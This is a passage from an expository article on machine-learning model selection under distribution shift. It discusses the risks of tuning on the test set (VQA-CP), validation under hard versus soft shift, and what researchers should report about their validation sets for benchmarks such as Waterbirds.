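Tuning on the test set can unintentionally produce a milder version of such an exploit. The researchers also tried penalizing a network for giving the correct answer when the question comes with a random image. A penalty strength of 12 gave the highest overall test accuracy, 55.4%, compared with the best published score of 52.0%, but it lowered accuracy on the held-out training questions from 64.7% to 54.2%. It was also less accurate than a strength of 5 on "other" test questions, which are hard to answer by guessing (44.2% compared with 46.0%).

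The usual check missed most of this damage. Researchers normally retrained their methods on VQA v2, an earlier version of the data with more even answers, and measured accuracy there. With a penalty strength of 12, accuracy was 2.7 points below the standard network's on VQA v2 but 10.5 points below it on the held-out questions. The paper therefore recommends holding out 8,000 training questions and testing the same trained model on both distributions.

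Tuning on the VQA-CP test set is worse than declaring a separate balanced validation set, because it leaves no unused questions for a final check and because the reversed correlation rewards a model for giving the opposite of the shortcut's answer. If a share $r$ of a two-class dataset is aligned, a model that always does this has accuracy $1-r$. That is 50% on a balanced set, no better than the shortcut itself, but 95% on a set where only 5% of examples are aligned. Tuning on a reversed set can therefore favour a model that depends on the background, when a balanced set would favour one that ignores it.

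### Shifts that nobody can sample in advance

Some developers can't collect shifted data. For example, a team testing a new air-quality sensor in November has no winter readings from it yet. A team also can't balance its data on a shortcut feature it hasn't identified.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) includes data from such a sensor among its seven engineering datasets. The paper tests 12 methods that predict a range meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. One method's ranges contained the true value at least 93% of the time on held-out readings from before December, but only 69–74% in each month from December to March.

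They tested every method at three levels of shift:

- With no shift, the training and test data came from a random split.
- With a soft shift, the test data were concentrated at one end of some variable, such as temperature, but still overlapped the training data.
- With a hard shift, the test data lay beyond the training range or came from a new regime, such as an engine fault that the model had never seen.

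All tuning used data from the training distribution. The researchers then checked whether the settings that most improved the validation score also most improved the test score. Their score rewards narrow ranges but heavily penalises those that miss the true value.

| | No shift | Soft shift | Hard shift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rank correlation between validation gain and test gain | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
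| Tuned settings beat the defaults | 59% | 58% | 49% |

Validation gains predicted test gains moderately well with no shift or a soft shift, but not with a hard shift. The average effect was near zero, but individual effects were large in both directions. For one method, the settings chosen by validation made the score 419% worse on a ship-engine dataset and 60% better on a building-energy dataset. Each correlation comes from 280 comparisons, but these cover only eight methods on seven datasets, so they aren't independent.

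The study concerns numerical predictions, not classification shortcuts, so it provides little evidence of how large the effect would be on Waterbirds. But matching the validation set to the training set assumes that what works on the training distribution will work later, and in this study that assumption failed under a hard shift. With a spurious correlation, the same assumption can lead to selecting the wrong model.

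Reweighting the validation set wouldn't solve the hard-shift problem. Lawal and colleagues describe an existing method that multiplies each validation error by $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$, where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probability densities of an input in the target and training distributions. The method needs validation examples in every region where the model will be used, but there are none beyond the training range, just as a skewed Waterbirds-100 validation set has no conflicting images.

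Using a shifted validation set also requires guessing which shift will occur. In the workshop paper *Avoiding Spurious Correlations*, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) tested existing methods on several image datasets. They argue that even methods without group annotations rely on unrealistic assumptions in their validation sets, and that the choice of shift could affect how well different methods perform. If so, a ranking of methods based on one shifted set may not hold for another.

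Researchers have found that group annotations in standard benchmarks don't fully capture the spurious correlations, so a validation set that balances the annotated feature can leave another shortcut in place.

### What researchers should report

Anyone who chooses a model with a shifted validation set should report:

- how many validation examples each group contains or, if the groups are unknown, where the examples came from;
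- the selection criterion and the labels needed to compute it;
- how many hyperparameter settings and checkpoints they compared, and the source of any settings they copied;
- whether they fitted any parameters to the validation data;
- whether every method had the same validation data and a comparable search.

For Waterbirds, a sentence or two would often be enough to describe model selection: "We chose among 20 settings by average accuracy on the 1,199 balanced validation images. Every baseline had the same search." Results tables could also add a column for the validation distribution next to the usual ticks and crosses for group labels.

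Where possible, researchers should select from the same candidate models twice, once with a skewed validation set and once with a shifted one, and report both results. The difference would show how much a method gains from the shifted data. The second selection usually requires only another set of validation scores, unless the validation set also determines when training stops, in which case it requires extra training.

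The table lists what each kind of validation set assumes and the strongest claim it can support.

| Validation set | What it assumes | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed, without group labels | The selection criterion works without knowledge of the shift | The method works without group labels or shifted data for selection |
| Skewed, with group labels | Someone knows the irrelevant feature and can annotate enough rare examples | The method works when developers know the shortcut but can't collect shifted data |
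| Omitted training domains | The training data come from several known domains, and new ones will be similar | The method works on similar new domains without validation data from outside the training domains |
| Shifted, from domains outside both training and test sets | The shift from training to validation resembles the later shift | The method works when developers can label data showing a similar shift |
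| Balanced | Developers can collect or construct labelled conflicting examples | The method works with a small labelled set that breaks the correlation |
| Separate sample from the test distribution | Developers can label data from the place where they will use the model | The method can reach this accuracy with oracle selection |
| The test set itself | The test examples are the only ones that matter | The method can fit this test set, which is no evidence that it generalises |
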